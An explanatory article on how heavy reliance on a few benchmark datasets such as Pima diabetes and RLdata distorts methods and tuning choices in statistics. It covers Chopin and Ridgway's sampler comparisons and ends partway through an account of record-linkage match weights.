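# How over-reliance on a few benchmark datasets distorts a field's methods and parameter choices

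## What is a canonical benchmark dataset, and why does a field settle on a few?

A benchmark dataset is a dataset that researchers use to compare methods. In statistics and machine learning, anyone who invents a new way to predict a disease, group similar objects or find duplicate records has to show that it works, usually by running it on data that others have used. A benchmark dataset is canonical when it is so common in a field that readers expect to see results on it for every new method. Many canonical datasets are small and old. Problems can arise when researchers design, tune and judge a method on one of these datasets and then apply it to data that look quite different.

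Record linkage, the task of deciding which records in one or more files refer to the same person or thing, provides an example. A group of statisticians built a model that finds duplicate records and, in the same step, estimates the size of the whole population, including people who appear on no list. Their main evidence for it came from RLdata500 and RLdata10000, two files of invented people. They then applied the model to records of people killed in the Syrian civil war. Murray (2020), in *Invited Discussion of "A Unified Framework for De-Duplication and Population Size Estimation"*, pointed out that they seemed to have let the results on the invented people guide the settings for the Syrian data, which "frankly seems like a bad idea". He had worked with files similar to the Syrian ones, including some that experts had linked by hand, and found that their errors followed very different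 patterns from the simple ones in RLdata.

Such settings are tuning parameters, values that the researcher chooses rather than the method estimates. A linkage method, for example, may need a figure for how often surnames contain typing mistakes. In Bayesian statistics, many tuning parameters are part of the prior. A Bayesian analysis describes what is unknown with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before the analyst takes the data into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose an analyst guesses that about 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have diabetes, then finds 30 cases in 100 files. The posterior will be centred somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. The analyst also chooses how tightly the prior clusters around 10 per cent, and a tighter prior keeps the posterior closer to that figure.

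Researchers usually judge a method by splitting a dataset in two. They fit the method to the training data and score it on the test data, which they have held back. With 768 patients, they might train on 600 and test on 168. They then compare the score with that of a baseline, which is an existing or simpler method. For a new diabetes predictor, the baseline could be logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Because the 168 test patients come from the same dataset as the other 600, a good score on them is weak evidence about patients in another country or decade. Splitting a single dataset cannot measure external validity, the extent to which a result on one dataset holds on other data.

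Writers on AI often use "benchmark" to mean a dataset together with the score computed on it, as in the 2021 definition that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes. A benchmark dataset is only the data.

Four canonical examples recur in statistics:

- **Iris** holds measurements of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. People who work on clustering, which means grouping similar items without knowing the groups in advance, hide the species names and check whether their method recovers them.
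- **The galaxy data** give the velocities of 82 galaxies. They serve for density estimation, the task of recovering the shape of the distribution from which a set of numbers came, and the usual question is how many clumps the galaxies form.
- **The Pima Indians diabetes data** cover 768 women of Pima heritage, with eight measurements each and a yes or no for diabetes. They are a standard test for binary regression, which predicts outcomes of that kind.
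- **RLdata500 and RLdata10000** contain 500 and 10,000 synthetic records with planted duplicates, for record linkage.

### Why the same files keep coming back

Fields settle on a few datasets largely because they are convenient. Murray attributes the status of the RLdata files largely to RecordLinkage, a popular package for the statistics language R that includes them. Iris spread partly through the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free public collection that dates from 1987. *Datasets* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) quotes Pat Langley, a machine-learning researcher, who recalls that colleagues took up the repository quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings on the same tasks.

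That second reason gets stronger as more papers use a dataset. Once ten papers have reported results on it, an eleventh can use those results as baselines with little extra work, whereas on a new dataset every baseline has to be run again. *AgentExpt* (2025), which links 108,825 AI papers to the datasets and baselines they use, reports that the reuse rate for baselines has stayed above 70 per cent in recent years.

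Reviewers also push researchers towards well-known datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, argue that researchers gain credibility by competing on a dataset everybody recognises, even where a more specific one might suit the problem better. A dataset can also become standard for reasons other than merit. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), this can happen because a model tested on a benchmark becomes popular, even if the benchmark's makers never intended it to be a standard. Only a small minority of proposed benchmarks ever spread widely, the paper reports.

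New data are also expensive, and sometimes dangerous to publish. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries labelled the pictures in ImageNet, the best-known dataset for image recognition. Only a few institutions hold medical records and the logs of self-driving cars. In 2006 the film service Netflix released roughly 100 million ratings for a public competition, with pseudonyms in place of user names. According to Barocas and colleagues, two researchers matched some of the subscribers to public ratings on another site, lawsuits and a federal inquiry followed, and Netflix cancelled its second competition. Existing data can also be hard to obtain. In research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that some datasets are rarely used because companies never shared them, owners release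 them only on request, or links no longer work.

Shared benchmarks are still useful. Murray, who has published on RLdata himself, calls benchmark datasets "a sort of lingua franca", useful for teaching, for exposition and as a sanity check. If a new clustering method finds six groups in iris, he writes, the method needs rethinking. The benefits can be larger. In the mid-1980s American funders had grown wary of AI research that promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the military research agency DARPA, enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create shared speech datasets and graded his programme by performance on them. Many people credit him with starting a run of rapid progress in speech recognition. Shared data also lower the cost of entry, since one well-funded group can pay for collection and labelling for everyone else.

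A field without common tests is no better off. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers on general-purpose models for satellite imagery and found evaluations on 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for 10.6 per cent of all evaluations, and 35 per cent of the papers with usable data tested on none of the ten most popular. Corley and colleagues argue that, as a result, nobody can tell which model is best. Even sharing a dataset did not always help. Two papers gave the same model scores of 30.1 and 62.2 out of 100 on the same crop-mapping benchmark, and the published details are too thin to explain the gap.

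Papers that name the same dataset may not have used the same data. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) audited papers related to SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. Of the 192 datasets for which at least two papers reported a size, 90 had more than one reported size. Pima, for example, appeared with 768, 769, 635 and 590 rows. Some of these versions are declared subsamples, but a reader who goes by the name alone may compare scores that come from different data.

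### How concentrated the testing is

The most thorough count of dataset use is several years old. In June 2021, Koch and colleagues downloaded Papers With Code, a catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used. To measure how much each research community concentrates on particular datasets, they kept 133 tasks, such as face recognition and image generation, with 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets. A paper that tests on three datasets counts as three uses.

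They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when a community uses all its datasets equally often and 1 when all use falls on a single one. If xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, and there are n datasets, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ),

and a correction for small samples multiplies this by n/(n − 1). Suppose a community has four datasets and ten uses, of which seven fall on one dataset and one on each of the others. The differences over all ordered pairs add up to 36, the denominator is 2 × 4 × 10 = 80, and G is 0.45. The correction, 4/3, brings it to 0.60.

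That is the median for a task in 2020. With task size and age held constant, the regression predicts a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was weaker in language processing, though how much weaker depended on how the statistical model was specified. Another measure of evenness, based on entropy, showed the same overall trend.

Communities also relied heavily on datasets borrowed from other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8 per cent of dataset use; in computer vision the corresponding figure was 71.9 per cent. Only 7.49 per cent of image-generation papers tested on data made for image generation. In most tasks, the majority of the distinct datasets in use had been made for that task, but researchers used them less, so a shortage of purpose-built datasets does not explain the borrowing. Koch and colleagues do not condemn borrowing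 as such, since it sometimes involves new labels that adapt the data to the new task, and sharing datasets has helped methods advance.

Their last analysis looked at where the datasets came from. Of 43,140 dataset uses in 26,535 papers, over half were of datasets from just twelve institutions, mostly elite Western ones. The catalogue held only 58.9 per cent of the papers from ten leading conferences in 2015–2020, but those papers drew 89.3 per cent of the citations, so the missing papers were mostly ones that few people cited.

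Since then the canonical set has changed. ImageNet use peaked in 2022, while use of datasets that test reasoning in language models grew rapidly, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). It is harder to say whether use has become more or less concentrated on a few datasets, because the newer counts cover single fields or measure something else.

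Two of them look much like the older picture. The recommender-systems survey covers 517 papers and 270 datasets; a few datasets dominate, and 46.1 per cent of them appear in one paper only. In the SMOTE literature, Intharah and colleagues grouped datasets cut from the same source into 491 families and found that half of all uses fall on 41 of them. These are small files, too. Among the entries with a printed size, half have 800 rows or fewer. (That corpus runs from 1972 to 2026, so it is no guide to the latest trend.)

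The satellite-imagery papers have a Gini coefficient of 0.51, with no steady rise after 2023. This is not far below the median of 0.60 in the older study, yet the field has no common core of benchmarks. The coefficient measures how unequally datasets are used, but not how likely two papers are to share one. With 401 benchmarks, most of them in only one or two papers, a moderately high value is compatible with near-total fragmentation. For AI evaluation more broadly, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered results on 2,273 benchmarks, and the top 25 account for barely a quarter of those results. The collection leans towards data that were easy to obtain.

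Influence over language-model benchmarks looks far more concentrated in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025). They scored each benchmark by its citations and its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, then divided the credit among its makers' institutions. The Gini coefficient was about 0.89, with three of 424 institutions holding nearly half of the total, and they found no statistically significant trend. The figure needs some caution because a language model guessed the authors' affiliations, a robustness check in the same paper starts from a baseline of 0.675, and citations and GitHub stars don't count actual uses. In their simulation of how benchmarks gain followers, even a low rate of new benchmarks was enough to break up the concentration. The older data don't fit that result well, because communities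 there produced plenty of new datasets and concentration still rose.

### Three different harms

Counts like these show which datasets researchers test on, but they cannot show that any method is worse as a result. That requires explaining how relying on a few datasets causes harm. It can do so in three ways, which critics of benchmarks often conflate.

Methods become fitted to easy problems. If nearly every method does well on the canonical dataset, researchers end up competing over small differences on a task that hardly needed a new method, and ideas that would help only on harder data get little reward. This can happen even if every published score is accurate. Murray cites this complaint about the Pima data in Bayesian computation and worries that RLdata could have the same effect on record linkage, because its errors are slight and its duplicates are well separated from its other records.

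A sound method can also give wrong results if researchers reuse parameter values fitted to an unrepresentative benchmark. For example, a linkage model with settings that assume clean records could treat two badly typed entries for one victim as two victims, which would change the estimated death toll.

Repeated use of a test set also inflates scores, a problem called adaptive overfitting. Suppose a team tries fifty variants of a diabetes predictor on the same 168 test patients and keeps the best. At an accuracy near 78 per cent, chance alone typically moves a score on so few patients by about three percentage points, so the winner of fifty equally good variants will look better than it is. A whole field can do the same over many years, as each paper builds on whichever earlier method scored highest. Wayne's speech researchers at first objected to two tests a year, but before long they "began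 to evaluate themselves every hour", according to the computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church, whom Barocas and colleagues quote.

New data from the same source would distinguish these problems. If researchers recruited another 168 women from the same population and measured them in the same way, an inflated score would tend to fall. A method that suits only easy problems, or a parameter that suits only this population, would still do as well, because both fail only where the data are different. The new test set would therefore correct the scores but leave external validity as uncertain as before.

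## What did the Pima diabetes data hide about Bayesian computation?

Statisticians often test new ways of computing a Bayesian posterior on the Pima Indians diabetes data. In *Leave Pima Indians Alone*, Chopin and Ridgway (2015) asked whether these data are hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones. They tested the leading samplers, algorithms that approximate a posterior by drawing random values, on Pima and seven similar datasets. A simple technique that some statisticians consider obsolete beat the more advanced ones.

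### From a reservation to a repository

The women in the dataset were Akimel O'odham, or River People, whom outsiders call Pima. They lived on the Gila River reservation near Phoenix, Arizona. *Digital Natives* (Radin, 2017) traces how their medical records became test material for algorithms. For centuries the community farmed with miles of irrigation canals. In the 1870s and 1880s non-Native farmers upstream diverted the river, famine followed, and the government sent canned and processed food. Early in the twentieth century a visiting anthropologist reported a single case of diabetes. When researchers from the US National Institutes of Health came to survey arthritis in 1963, they found an extremely high rate of diabetes.

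Two years later they began a study of diabetes itself. They asked every resident aged five or over to take part, and examined participants about every two years. They planned to stop after ten years but continued for more than forty. Radin writes that knowledge of the disease advanced a great deal in that time, but that rates of diabetes and obesity in the community had not discernibly fallen by the turn of the century.

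The benchmark dataset is a small extract from that study. In 1988 Jack Smith and four colleagues used the records of 768 women, all at least 21 years old, to test an early neural network called ADAP. They trained it on 576 women and had it forecast which of the other 192 would develop diabetes within five years. According to the file's original documentation, *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, ADAP correctly classified 76 per cent of the women with diabetes and 76 per cent of those without. Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins University gave the file to the UCI repository in May 1990.

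David Aha, who had started the repository as a graduate student, told Radin that the file suited the algorithms of the day because it was all tables and not too large, so "people could work with it". Researchers soon used the data for work unrelated to diabetes, including algorithms that predict fires under New York's manhole covers. By March 2017 the dataset's UCI page had received nearly 260,000 views. Radin is mainly concerned that the community lost control of information about its members. In 2009 the community passed an ordinance that regulates health research on the reservation and requires researchers to state who will own the data.

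In 1990 the reservation had the highest recorded prevalence of type 2 diabetes of any geographically defined population, and 268 of the 768 women, or 35 per cent, tested positive. That limits the data's external validity, but people who work on Bayesian computation can ignore this because they only want a posterior to compute, and they need to know how difficult the computation is.

### One name, several datasets

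The eight predictors are number of pregnancies, blood glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test, diastolic blood pressure, skin fold thickness on the upper arm, insulin, body mass index, a score for family history of diabetes, and age. The documentation lists no missing values, yet some of the women have a blood pressure or body mass index of zero. *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the help page in the popular R package mlbench, describes these values as physically impossible and offers a second copy of the data in which zeros count as missing in five columns. Anyone who overlooks the problem treats missing values as measurements. For example, the average insulin level in the original documentation, 79.8, includes the zeros.

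Researchers have dealt with the zeros in different ways, and each way produces a different dataset.

| Women | How the version arises |
|---|---|
| 768 | Keep every record and treat zeros as measurements |
| 757 | Delete the 11 women with a body mass index of zero |
| 532 | Leave out insulin, which has the most gaps, then delete women with any other gap |
| 392 | Keep all eight predictors and delete every woman with a gap |
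| 200 | Take a random subset of the 532 for training |

DASL's *Pima*, a copy for teaching statistics, is the version with 757 women. Chopin and Ridgway used the one with 532. They give it eight covariates (predictors), but their count includes the intercept, the constant term in a regression, so there are seven predictors where the UCI file has eight. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) states that it kept only cases with nonzero values but reports all 768, the total before any deletion. The audit by Intharah and colleagues found still other row counts.

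A sampler's score on one version of the Pima data is a poor guide to its score on another, because the versions produce different posteriors. Under the same model, a posterior from 200 women is usually less regular in shape than one from 532 and roughly 1.6 times as wide, since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

The UCI repository no longer offers the file. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) described it as still there, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) listed the entry as unavailable. These surveys date the removal only roughly, because a survey can repeat an outdated description. UCI does not seem to have published a date or a reason, so connecting the removal with Radin's criticism would be a guess. Copies remain on the data-sharing site Kaggle and in R packages. OpenML, another data-sharing site, includes a copy it credits to Sigillito in two of its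 standard benchmark collections. *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.tabular.pima_diabetes*, from the current software library TorchUncertainty, still calls it the "UCI" dataset but downloads it from OpenML.

### A posterior that is almost a bell curve

A binary regression gives each predictor a coefficient that measures how strongly it pushes the outcome towards yes or no. Write β for the list of coefficients, xᵢ for the predictors of woman i, and yᵢ for her outcome, which is 1 if she has diabetes and −1 if she does not. The model gives her actual outcome the probability F(yᵢβᵀxᵢ), where F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. In logistic regression F(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In probit regression, a close relative, F is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If D stands for the data, the posterior is

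p(β | D) = p(β) × ∏ᵢ F(yᵢβᵀxᵢ) / p(D).

The numerator of this fraction, the prior times the probability of every woman's outcome, is easy to compute for any given β, but the denominator, p(D), is the integral of the numerator over all possible values of β and has no exact formula. With one coefficient, an analyst could estimate the integral by evaluating the numerator at 100 points and adding up the results. With eight coefficients, a grid with 100 values for each has 100⁸ points, or ten million billion, so Bayesian statisticians need approximations and samplers.

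On Pima, however, the posterior is close to a Gaussian (a bell curve). Its logarithm is a sum of one term for each woman and one for the prior. In logistic or probit regression with a Gaussian prior, every term is concave (it curves downwards everywhere), so the sum has a single peak. The peak is also narrow, because the data cover 532 women and the model has only eight coefficients. Almost any smooth peak is close to a parabola over a narrow range, and a distribution whose logarithm is a downward parabola is Gaussian.

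The Laplace approximation uses this directly. It finds the peak with Newton's method, a standard procedure for maximising a function, and measures the curvature there. It then estimates the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same centre and curvature. For example, if the coefficients do not interact and the curvature for one of them is 25, its standard deviation is 1/√25 = 0.2.

The Laplace approximation uses only the posterior's shape at its peak, so it can miss lopsidedness further out. Expectation propagation (EP) also produces a Gaussian but is designed to match the whole posterior. It begins by replacing each woman's term F(yᵢβᵀxᵢ) with a Gaussian stand-in. Then, for one woman at a time, it swaps the stand-in for the true term, computes the mean and covariance of the resulting distribution, and adjusts the stand-in so that the overall approximation has that mean and covariance. It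 cycles through the women until the stand-ins stop changing.

To measure how good these approximations are, Chopin and Ridgway compared the approximate distribution q of each coefficient with its true distribution p, using

accuracy = 1 − ½ ∫ |q(βⱼ) − p(βⱼ | D)| dβⱼ.

This score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. An approximation with the right shape but a centre one tenth of a standard deviation off scores 0.96. They approximated the true distributions by running a sampler for a very long time. EP scored about 0.99 for every coefficient on all the moderate-sized datasets, even with a prior that makes the problem harder. Laplace was less accurate, and on some data much less accurate. EP took at most seven times as long as Laplace but was still nearly instant, and they concluded that it could safely replace samplers on data like these. Little theory existed to guarantee EP's results,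 so a careful user might still want to check them with an exact method.

### The simplest sampler is nearly perfect

Importance sampling is such a method. It draws values from an approximation q, here the Gaussian from EP, and gives each one a weight to correct for the difference between q and the posterior:

w(β) = p(β) p(D | β) / q(β).

The weights are large for values that q produces too seldom and small for those it produces too often. The weighted average of the draws estimates the posterior mean, and enough draws make the error as small as the analyst likes.

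If q were exactly the posterior, every draw would have the same weight. The more unequal the weights, the fewer draws really count, and the effective sample size (ESS) measures how many do:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

The efficiency factor is the effective sample size (ESS) divided by the number of draws, N. Four draws with equal weights have an ESS of 4 and an efficiency factor of 100 per cent. If the weights are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the ESS is 100/52, or about 1.9, and the efficiency factor is 48 per cent.

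Chopin and Ridgway made 500,000 draws on each of eight datasets that, in their judgement, represent the studies in the literature. These are their figures for probit regression with a Gaussian prior. (The article that Chopin and Ridgway (2017) published in *Statistical Science* adds another fast approximation, variational Bayes; the figures here date from 2015.)

| Dataset | Cases | Coefficients, with intercept | Efficiency factor |
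|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 532 | 8 | 99.5% |
| German credit | 999 | 25 | 97.9% |
| Australian credit | 690 | 15 | 95.6% |
| Heart | 270 | 14 | 95.2% |
| Plasma | 32 | 3 | 90.0% |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 10 | 82.9% |
| Liver | 579 | 11 | 74.2% |
| Elections | 2,015 | 52 | 21.4% |

On Pima, the 500,000 draws were about as informative as 497,500 independent draws from the posterior itself. An efficiency factor that high means the weights typically varied by only about 7 per cent around their average, so the Gaussian was already very close to the posterior. The calculation took 38 seconds on a desktop computer. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the draws more evenly than chance would, cut the typical squared error of the posterior means by a further factor of 29.

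Chopin and Ridgway describe all eight factors as close to one, although that description fits Elections less well. Even for Elections, the draws were worth about 107,000 independent ones, more than enough for most purposes. The table also suggests that the number of coefficients only partly determines how difficult a posterior is. German credit has more than twice as many coefficients as Liver but a much higher efficiency factor.

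### The advanced samplers lose

Most Bayesian computation relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. An MCMC sampler moves from one value of β to another so that, over a long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Because each value depends on the one before, neighbouring values tend to be similar, and a thousand values usually carry less information than a thousand independent draws. The comparison covered four MCMC samplers.

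Gibbs sampling divides the unknowns into groups and draws one group at a time while holding the others fixed. For probit regression, it adds a hidden score for each woman, equal to βᵀxᵢ plus random noise, and she has diabetes if the score is positive. The sampler alternates between drawing the scores given β, which is easy, and drawing β given the scores, which is an ordinary linear regression problem with an exact solution. Anyone who changes the model or the prior may have to work out new steps, and finding them for logistic regression has been a research topic in itself.

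Random-walk Metropolis needs only a function that computes the posterior's numerator. It proposes a random step from the current β. If the posterior is higher at the new point, the algorithm moves there; if the posterior is half as high, the algorithm moves with probability one half and otherwise stays. It explores slowly when the steps are too small and rejects most of them when they are too large. Chopin and Ridgway took the shape of the steps from the Gaussian approximation and their size from a theoretical formula, 2.38/√p standard deviations for p coefficients.

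Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats β as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for L small steps of size ε, and then accepts or rejects the end point. Because the slope guides the particle, it can travel far and still end somewhere probable. The user must choose L, ε and a mass matrix, which adjusts for coefficients that vary on different scales. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) removes the need to choose L by extending the path until it starts to double back. The statistical program Stan made NUTS widely available.

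To compare these with importance sampling (IS), Chopin and Ridgway defined an inefficiency ratio. For a method M it combines the mean squared error of an estimate, MSE, with the computing time, CPU:

inefficiency of M = (MSE of M × CPU of M) / (MSE of IS × CPU of IS).

A value of 5 means that M needs about five times as much computing for the same accuracy, because a sampler's squared error is inversely proportional to its running time. The 2015 text inverts the ratio of the two computing times, which is probably a mistake because it would favor slower methods.

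All four MCMC samplers did significantly worse than importance sampling on these datasets. HMC and NUTS did not clearly beat random-walk Metropolis, which is far simpler. Gibbs sampling did no better than the general-purpose methods, even though the test used the combination of model and prior that suits it best. Chopin and Ridgway used the fast Gaussian approximations to calibrate both random-walk Metropolis and HMC, so a poor starting point did not put either at a disadvantage.

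One of their settings, a path length (L times ε) fixed at 1, probably did make HMC less efficient. On a perfect Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a path of length s takes the particle from x to x cos s + v sin s, where v is the random push. At s = 1 the correlation between neighbouring draws is cos 1, or 0.54, while a path of length π/2 would make the draws independent. But a better path length would hardly have changed the result on Pima, because importance sampling already provides independent draws there almost perfectly. It also evaluates the posterior only once per draw, whereas HMC has to compute a slope at every step along the path.

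### Three harder datasets

But importance sampling failed on three datasets with more predictors: Musk (476 cases, 95 coefficients), Sonar (208 cases, 61 coefficients) and DNA (400 cases, 180 coefficients). In each, a few draws received nearly all the weight.

A simplified calculation shows how that happens. Suppose the coefficients are independent and the Gaussian approximation is slightly wrong for each, so that each one multiplies the efficiency by 0.95. The overall efficiency for p coefficients is then 0.95 to the power p. That is 66 per cent for 8 coefficients but about 0.01 per cent for 180, which makes 500,000 draws equivalent to only about 50. The posteriors for Musk, Sonar and DNA are also likely to be less regular than Pima's, because with fewer cases per coefficient they are much less constrained to a Gaussian shape. Pima has 66 cases for each coefficient, Musk has five, Sonar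 has between three and four, and DNA has about two.

Chopin and Ridgway replaced importance sampling with tempered sequential Monte Carlo, a related but more robust method. It starts with a large set of draws from the Gaussian approximation and moves them toward the posterior in stages. At each stage it reweights the draws, copies those with large weights, drops many with small ones, and spreads out the copies with a few random-walk steps. When the approximation is good, a single stage is enough and the method reduces to importance sampling.

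They also dropped HMC because they could not find settings that made it perform reasonably. They gave Gibbs sampling, NUTS, random-walk Metropolis and sequential Monte Carlo the same computing time and 50 separate runs each. None was far ahead on all three datasets. Random-walk Metropolis was consistently best or second best, which surprised them because the number of steps it needs to cross the posterior grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. Sequential Monte Carlo did less well on DNA, where the EP approximation used to calibrate it was less accurate, but it is easier to run on many processors at once.

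Clearer differences appeared when they made the problem harder in another way, by asking which predictors belong in the model instead of estimating every coefficient. For Musk, that means weighing 2⁹⁵ possible combinations. They ran a version of sequential Monte Carlo and an established Gibbs sampler for 15 minutes each and repeated the test 50 times. The estimates from sequential Monte Carlo varied much less from run to run.

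### What an easy test cannot show

On Pima, 100 draws from importance sampling are worth 99.5 independent draws from the exact posterior, so improving the quality of individual draws can gain at most half of one per cent. A new sampler may still seem like a big advance if its inventors compare it only with something slower. According to Chopin and Ridgway, most papers compared a new algorithm only with Gibbs sampling, on a few small datasets. Such a paper could report a large improvement without revealing that the new method was still slower than importance sampling.

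The Pima results are therefore no evidence that HMC is a bad method. Its theoretical advantage over a random walk grows with the number of coefficients, and is small with only eight. For the same reason, success on Pima would be little evidence that HMC works on the large problems people need it for. Chopin and Ridgway suspect that a binary regression on a small dataset may be no more informative for comparing general-purpose samplers than a plain Gaussian with the same number of dimensions. Murray later extended their argument to record linkage.

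Their evidence concerns one family of models, and they call for further study before anyone applies the findings to others. For instance, a posterior with several separate peaks poses difficulties that could not appear with any of these datasets. The tests on harder data cover only three datasets and lack a usable HMC, so they do not show how HMC compares with the other methods when there are many predictors.

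Chopin and Ridgway advise researchers who want to keep using binary regression as a test to choose datasets with more than 100 covariates and to include at least a properly calibrated random-walk Metropolis sampler as a baseline. The threshold is a rule of thumb, since DNA is the only one of their own datasets that passes it. They emphasize the number of covariates rather than the number of cases because of computing time. The running time of EP, for example, grows in proportion to the number of cases but with the cube of the number of covariates, so doubling the covariates multiplies it by eight.

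They also used general recipes to set the tuning parameters, rather than tuning any method separately for each dataset. They point out that an hour of a programmer's time costs about a thousand times as much as an hour of computing, and that a method that needs a lot of trial and error may be useless to all but a few experts. General recipes also help benchmarking, because the settings they produce cannot be fitted to the quirks of one familiar dataset.

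### Robert's objection

Christian Robert, a statistician who blogs as Xi'an, praised the survey in *Leave the Pima Indians alone!* but disagreed with the message of its title. He admitted that he was "definitely guilty of such a sin" himself, and agreed that the logistic posterior is too regular to pose a real challenge. But he did not see why a faster and more accurate method should disqualify the data, and he pointed out that the exact value is always a better answer than a Monte Carlo estimate. Researchers run these tests to check new samplers, not to learn more about the women in the study, and a nearly exact answer gives them a reference value. For really big datasets, there is neither a benchmark method nor a reference value.

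Robert's argument is strong when the aim is to find mistakes. The posterior mean on Pima is known almost exactly, so a new sampler that gets it wrong can be seen at once to have a bug or a flaw. Such checks are less certain on harder data, for which Chopin and Ridgway took their "true" distributions from a long run of Gibbs sampling, one of the methods they were testing. But Robert also wants to use data like Pima to compare relative speed, and his argument for that is weaker. Importance sampling was the fastest method on Pima but failed on DNA, so choosing a method by its speed on Pima would have led to the wrong choice for DNA.

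### A larger collection of posteriors

Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *posteriordb*, a public database that can serve both purposes. Each entry is a posterior defined by a model and a dataset. The database held 147 posteriors, from 120 models, including epidemic models and neural networks, and 91 datasets. For 46 of them, it also supplied at least 10,000 nearly independent reference draws that had passed several checks. These draws are another form of Robert's reference values. They limit precision, because the average of 10,000 independent draws is uncertain by one hundredth of a standard deviation.

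Magnusson and colleagues write that many easy posteriors are convenient for testing whether an algorithm is correct, but that developing or comparing algorithms requires hard ones. Roughly a third of the posteriors in their collection were easy, and they regretted including so many: "In hindsight, more difficult posteriors are more relevant, especially for developing algorithms."

Testing a method on varied posteriors can reveal weaknesses that Pima alone would miss. Pathfinder is a fast method that approximates a posterior with a Gaussian. Its developers ran it on 20 posteriors from the database, where it needed less computation than the alternatives and was usually more accurate than ADVI, an older approximation method. On one model of basketball plays, however, the simpler form of ADVI came more than ten times closer to the reference. That model's posterior has several peaks, and Pathfinder's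 search could get stuck on a minor one, while the random noise in ADVI's search helped it escape. Pima's posterior has only one peak, so it could not have exposed this problem.

The database does not fully solve the problem of missing references that Robert raised. More than two thirds of its posteriors had no reference draws, in some cases because the posteriors were too difficult. Most of the reference draws come from Stan's version of NUTS and are accepted only if the run passes checks designed to detect that sampler's failures. Posteriors that NUTS samples poorly are therefore less likely to have a reference, although workarounds exist. For a standard example about coaching in eight schools, Magnusson and colleagues rewrote the model in an equivalent form that NUTS can handle and used those draws as the reference for the difficult version.

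### Still in use

A decade after Chopin and Ridgway's appeal, the Pima data continue to appear in new work on samplers. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (2026) demonstrates HMC on the 200-woman version and cites their paper when it introduces this "popular" dataset. The data work well as a teaching example, because a small dataset lets a student see why a badly tuned sampler can struggle even with an easy posterior. Without adjusting for the coefficients' different scales, the tutorial had to use a step size of 0.000021, and two of the coefficients still mixed slowly (the sampler took a long time to explore their range). After a short warm-up run to estimate the scales, it could use a step size of 0.11, about 5,000 times as large, and all the coefficients mixed well.

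*Proximal Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2025) uses the same 200 women to show that a new sampler performs better than an earlier one. It describes them all as diabetic, although a regression also needs women without diabetes. The choice of data has some justification here because the method is for priors with a sharp corner, where the slopes that HMC relies on do not exist. This posterior is therefore less smooth than the one Chopin and Ridgway studied. But the data have so few predictors that the result says little about how the method would perform with hundreds.

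Other papers omit Pima but still use the datasets that often appear alongside it. *Gaussian Invariant Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) tests a new sampler on several logistic regression datasets from earlier papers, including Heart and Australian credit. It reports effective sample sizes 1.5 to 3 times those of MALA, an older sampler that also uses the slope of the posterior. On Heart, 10,000 draws from the new sampler were typically equivalent to about 3,500 independent draws. In Chopin and Ridgway's test, 10,000 importance-sampling draws would have been equivalent to about 9,500. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the models, priors and definitions of effective sample size differ. Still, both samplers in the 2025 comparison used a Laplace approximation for their settings, so importance sampling from that approximation would have been an easy baseline to add.

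## Why are the errors in synthetic record-linkage files unlike those in real files?

RLdata500 and RLdata10000 are standard benchmarks in record linkage, much as the Pima data are in Bayesian computation. The Pima data describe real women, but a computer program generated both the people in the RLdata files and the errors in their records. Good results on these files are evidence of how a method will perform on real data only if the generated errors resemble those that clerks, witnesses and patients make.

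### How a program decides that two records match

In 1959 Howard Newcombe and three colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The files shared no identity number, and no single field was reliable. One husband's surname, for example, is Ayad on the marriage record and Ayot on the birth record. But names, initials and birthplaces together identified most couples. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, report that the program found about 98.3 per cent of the true matches and that about 0.7 per cent of its links were wrong.

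Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned this approach into a formal theory in 1969, and it is still the most widely used. Their method compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field. A field agrees with probability m when both records belong to the same person, and with probability u when they belong to different people. Record errors lower m, because a typing mistake makes a person's two records disagree. Common values raise u, because different people often share them. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's match weight, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

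Suppose that surnames have m = 0.95 and u = 0.01, and that years of birth have m = 0.90 and u = 0.02.

| | Surname | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | log₂(0.95/0.01) = 6.6 | log₂(0.90/0.02) = 5.5 |
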